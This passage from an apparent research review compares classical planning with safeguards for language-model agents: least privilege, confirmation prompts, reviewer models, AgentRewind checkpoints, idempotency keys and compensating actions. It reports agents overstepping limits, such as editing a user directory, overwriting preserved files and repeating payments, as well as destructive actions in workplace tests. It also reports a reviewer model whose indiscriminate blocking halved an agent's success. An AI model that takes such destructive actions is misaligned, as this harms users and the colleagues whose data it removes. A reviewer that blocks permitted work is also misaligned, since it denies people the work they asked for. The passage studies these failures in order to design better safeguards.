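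The most direct way to protect a condition is to remove the actions that could make it false. This is the principle of *least privilege*, which gives an agent only the access it needs for the current task. Kovalenko and Redchych describe Progent, a 2025 system that applies least-privilege rules to each tool call, and POLAR, a 2026 system that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

In planning terms, least privilege removes actions from the set $A$. If none of the remaining actions can delete the fact "the notes exist", no plan can delete the notes. An agent that only renumbers pages doesn't need permission to delete documents, and the agent that called itself "Alex Turner" didn't need to edit the user directory.

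A rule against a dangerous action is harder to write when the task requires that action. An agent cannot free disk space without deleting something, so its permissions have to allow it to delete the cache but not the dataset. If nobody has specified beforehand which files it may delete, the harness can ask the user to confirm each deletion.

Asking users to confirm an action helps only if they know enough to judge it. A user who believes that a live website is a leftover duplicate will probably approve deleting it. EffectWorld doesn't test this problem, because its simulated user approves every proposal it recognizes, even one that concerns the wrong item. Frequent requests for approval also slow the work down, and users may stop reading them.

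A second language model, rather than the user, can review the agent's actions. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tried this on 82 engineering tasks. A reviewer with 4 billion parameters checked every tool call and blocked any it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while the weaker GPT-5.4 mini's rate hardly changed.

In one case, the reviewer stopped the agent from altering a reference file it had been told to preserve, so at least some of the blocks were reasonable. The trial showed that indiscriminate review can greatly hinder an agent's work, but it did not measure how much damage the reviewer prevented.

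### Returning to an earlier point

Zhuang and colleagues designed AgentRewind for errors that get past such checks. Every time the model makes a decision, the software saves a checkpoint

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of the files in its workspace. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a note about what went wrong. The software restores the context and the files together, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

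AgentRewind makes changes to files reversible, so an agent can backtrack during execution. A planner also backtracks, but before it has changed anything in the world.

The 82 tasks are a good test because their subgoals interact. Each has between 5 and 12 requirements. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's history and also recover work that colleagues lost when someone deleted their branches. The lost work survives only as unreferenced data, which the cleanup destroys. The relevant causal link is

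$$\text{start} \xrightarrow{\;\text{lost work still exists}\;} \text{put the work back on a branch}.$$

The cleanup threatens this link, and promotion resolves the threat by moving the cleanup after the recovery.

The agents could submit their work repeatedly. After each failed submission, a program told them about the first requirement they had not met, and a run ended after five failures in a row on the same one. The table shows average success rates over three runs:

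| Response to a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The advantage of rewinding over starting again was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.4 mini.

One task shows why rewinding can be better than continuing or starting again. An agent had to repair an astronomy library and build a catalog while preserving six deliberately broken test files. It ran the catalog program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. When the agent continued from there, it tried to recreate the broken files but could not reproduce their exact contents. Starting again restored the original files but lost the repairs, and all 26 new attempts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent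 returned to the moment before it ran the program, keeping both its repairs and the original files. It then used the right setting and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and let two copies of the agent continue from each, one that could rewind and one that could not. The copies that could rewind completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for the others.

A program alerted these agents to problems. An agent that deletes a file not covered by any requirement gets no such alert, so it has no reason to rewind.

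### Why a restored agent may pay twice

AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace. Let $x_t$ be the state of everything else, including other people's inboxes and bank accounts. If the agent rewinds from step $T$ to step $k$, the result is

$$(c_T, s_T, x_T) \;\longrightarrow\; (c_k + \text{notes},\; s_k,\; x_T).$$

An email the agent sent between these steps is part of $x_T$, so it stays in the recipient's inbox. Rewinding removes only the agent's own record of sending it.

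Rewinding to a checkpoint can lead an agent to repeat an action. Suppose an agent saves a checkpoint at step 20, pays a $400 invoice at step 23, damages a spreadsheet at step 25, and rewinds to step 20. The restored context shows the invoice as unpaid. Unless the agent recorded the payment in a note that survives the rewind, it would reasonably pay the supplier a second time, for a total of $800.

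A payment made before step 20 would be safe, because AgentRewind restores earlier results from its log instead of repeating the actions. The danger comes from the steps that the agent has discarded.

An experiment by Zhuang and colleagues suggests that rewinding an agent's context without also restoring its files can be worse than not rewinding at all. GPT-5.4's success rate was 43.9% when they restored only the context, compared with 62.2% without rewinding. Restoring both fixes the mismatch for files, but a sent email or a completed payment can't be undone this way.

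Agents can also repeat a write without rewinding. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study by Jiapeng Li in which frontier agents did so in 56–74% of episodes where the result of the first attempt was still pending or the system had delivered the request twice. The usual protection is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the software attaches to a request. The service does not carry out a second request with the same key. In Li's study, such keys reduced repeated writes from 28% to 4%.

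The key protects an agent that has rewound only if the key stays the same. The harness could derive it from the invoice number, for instance. If the agent generates a new random key after rewinding, the service will treat the second payment as a new one.

### Transactions and compensating actions

Databases have long supported *transactions*, which group several writes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an agent makes its changes inside a transaction and finds a problem before committing them, the database can discard them all, and other users typically never see them.

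Transactions are less useful when an action has effects outside the database. An airline will not usually hold a seat open while an agent spends an hour on other bookings, and an email service cannot withdraw a message that someone has read. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long job into a series of smaller transactions, which they called a *saga*. Each step has a *compensating action* that undoes its effect as far as possible. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then finds that no car is available, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight.

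Compensation resembles the cleanup goals in Weld and Etzioni's restore constraints and has the same weaknesses. A compensating action has its own preconditions, such as a cancellation deadline that has not yet passed. It may also not fully restore the earlier state. Cancelling a flight can incur a fee, and sending a correction doesn't make the recipient forget the original email.

To limit the damage if a later step fails, software should carry out reversible steps first and leave irreversible ones until it has checked everything else. An agent should therefore finish and test the spreadsheet before paying the invoice. Promotion and demotion reorder steps to remove a threat within the plan, but this ordering is useful even when no step threatens another.

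None of the trials above tested compensating actions, so they do not show how well language model agents choose them. An agent would also need a reliable record of what it has done outside its workspace. The harness has to keep that record, since a rewind or a summary can remove it from the agent's context.

### Who supplies the protected conditions

Every safeguard needs some standard for what counts as wrong. The table compares the safeguards with their closest counterparts in classical planning and shows where the standard came from in each case:

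| Safeguard | Classical counterpart | Source of the conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside critics | Plan validation | The benchmark's designers |
| Self-criticism | Plan validation | The domain description in the prompt |
| Precondition stage | Shakey's execution monitor | The language model |
| Review for leftover mess | Restore constraints | The language model |
| Effect labels | Add and delete lists | The tool's provider |
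| Least privilege | A smaller set of actions | An administrator or the user |
| Rewinding | Backtracking | The tests that report a failure |
| Compensation | Cleanup goals | Whoever wrote the compensating action |

*Grading the Graders* (2026) catalogs failures in systems that check language models' reasoning and traces all of them to how the system determined what to check, rather than to the checker's judgment. One checker had passed all 42 of its own tests but still failed, because the language model it was supposed to check had given it the wrong subproblems and because it never saw the final answer. In another kind of failure, the checker tested a condition that the model it was checking had set.

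The same problem arises when an agent writes its own list of protected conditions. If it fails to identify the colleague's dataset as something anyone needs, it will leave the dataset off the list, and the plan to delete the dataset will pass every check.

The agent is in a better position to list the conditions its own plan depends on. The harness could require it to record why it is making the backup when it makes it. Conditions that matter to other people have to come from those people, or from facts about ownership that the harness can look up.

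### The objection that complete models do not exist

Formal checks depend on a description of what each action does, and they miss any effect that the description omits. A person can write a complete description for a blocks world in a few lines. Nobody has one for a company's software, where one update may trigger hidden rules, or for a shell command, which can run any program on the machine.

One reply is that a useful check doesn't need a complete model. To protect a backup, the harness only has to identify which calls *might* delete it. If a call's effects are unclear, the harness can treat it as destructive and request confirmation. Kambhampati and colleagues make a related point about mission planning at NASA, where each reviewer can certify only that a plan raises no objection from their own point of view.

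Language models can also help write the missing descriptions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote critics for the scheduling tasks, and after Gundawar and colleagues made small corrections, mostly to syntax, these critics worked as well as the originals. Bachner and Gamliel removed the action for starting a microwave from a kitchen example. The planner correctly reported that it could not heat the soup, and the language model identified the missing action.

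*AutoPyVerifier* (2026) automates more of this work. A language model drafts small checking programs, then a search revises them and selects a compact set that best predicts whether an answer is right. The search improved the predictions by up to 55 points on the F1 scale, which runs to 100 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A gain that large implies that some of the first drafts were poor.

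These replies work best for narrow-purpose tools. A calendar tool that writes to one event can change very little, so the harness can usually identify what is at risk. For an arbitrary shell script, assuming the worst would mean stopping almost every command. Drafting descriptions with a language model doesn't solve this either, since the model may have no information about a hidden rule.

Checkpoints have an advantage here because they require no prediction. AgentRewind records which files have changed, whatever the command was supposed to do. A harness could also run the command on a copy of the files, compare the changes with the list of protected conditions, and apply the changes only if they affect nothing on the list. This would catch an unexpected deletion without a model of the shell. It would not work for emails, payments or other services that the harness cannot copy.

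### Whether checks work better than instructions

Prediction 5 was that checking each action against recorded conditions prevents more harm than asking the model to be careful. No trial here compares the two on the same tasks while counting both the harm and the work completed, so the evidence is indirect.

The self-criticism experiment by Bohnet and colleagues supports part of the prediction. Asking the model to check each action against stated preconditions helped far more than asking it to verify the plan in general. But the model did the checking itself, and the experiment measured whether plans were valid rather than whether they caused harm. Idempotency keys are closer to what the prediction describes because they work even if the agent has lost track of what it did, but they protect against only one kind of mistake.

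Instructions can also be effective, though how well they work seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. In OpenAI's workplace tests, a written policy on when to ask for confirmation stopped GPT-5.6 Sol's destructive actions. SABENCH's instruction to ask before risky writes reduced unauthorized writes but did not eliminate them.

The reviewer nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate, and a similar drop could make the prediction fail. That trial did not test the prediction directly, because the reviewer used its own judgment instead of a list of recorded conditions. Checking actions against a short, specific list should block far fewer legitimate ones, but these trials did not measure that.

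The prediction is therefore plausible when someone has recorded the conditions and the harness can determine the tools' effects. Otherwise, a check has nothing to compare the action with, and a careful model may do better. A direct test could use a set of tasks like the disk-space example. One group of agents would be told only to be careful, a second would also see the list of protected conditions, and for a third the harness would enforce the list. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of the benefit comes from enforcement rather than from having the list.
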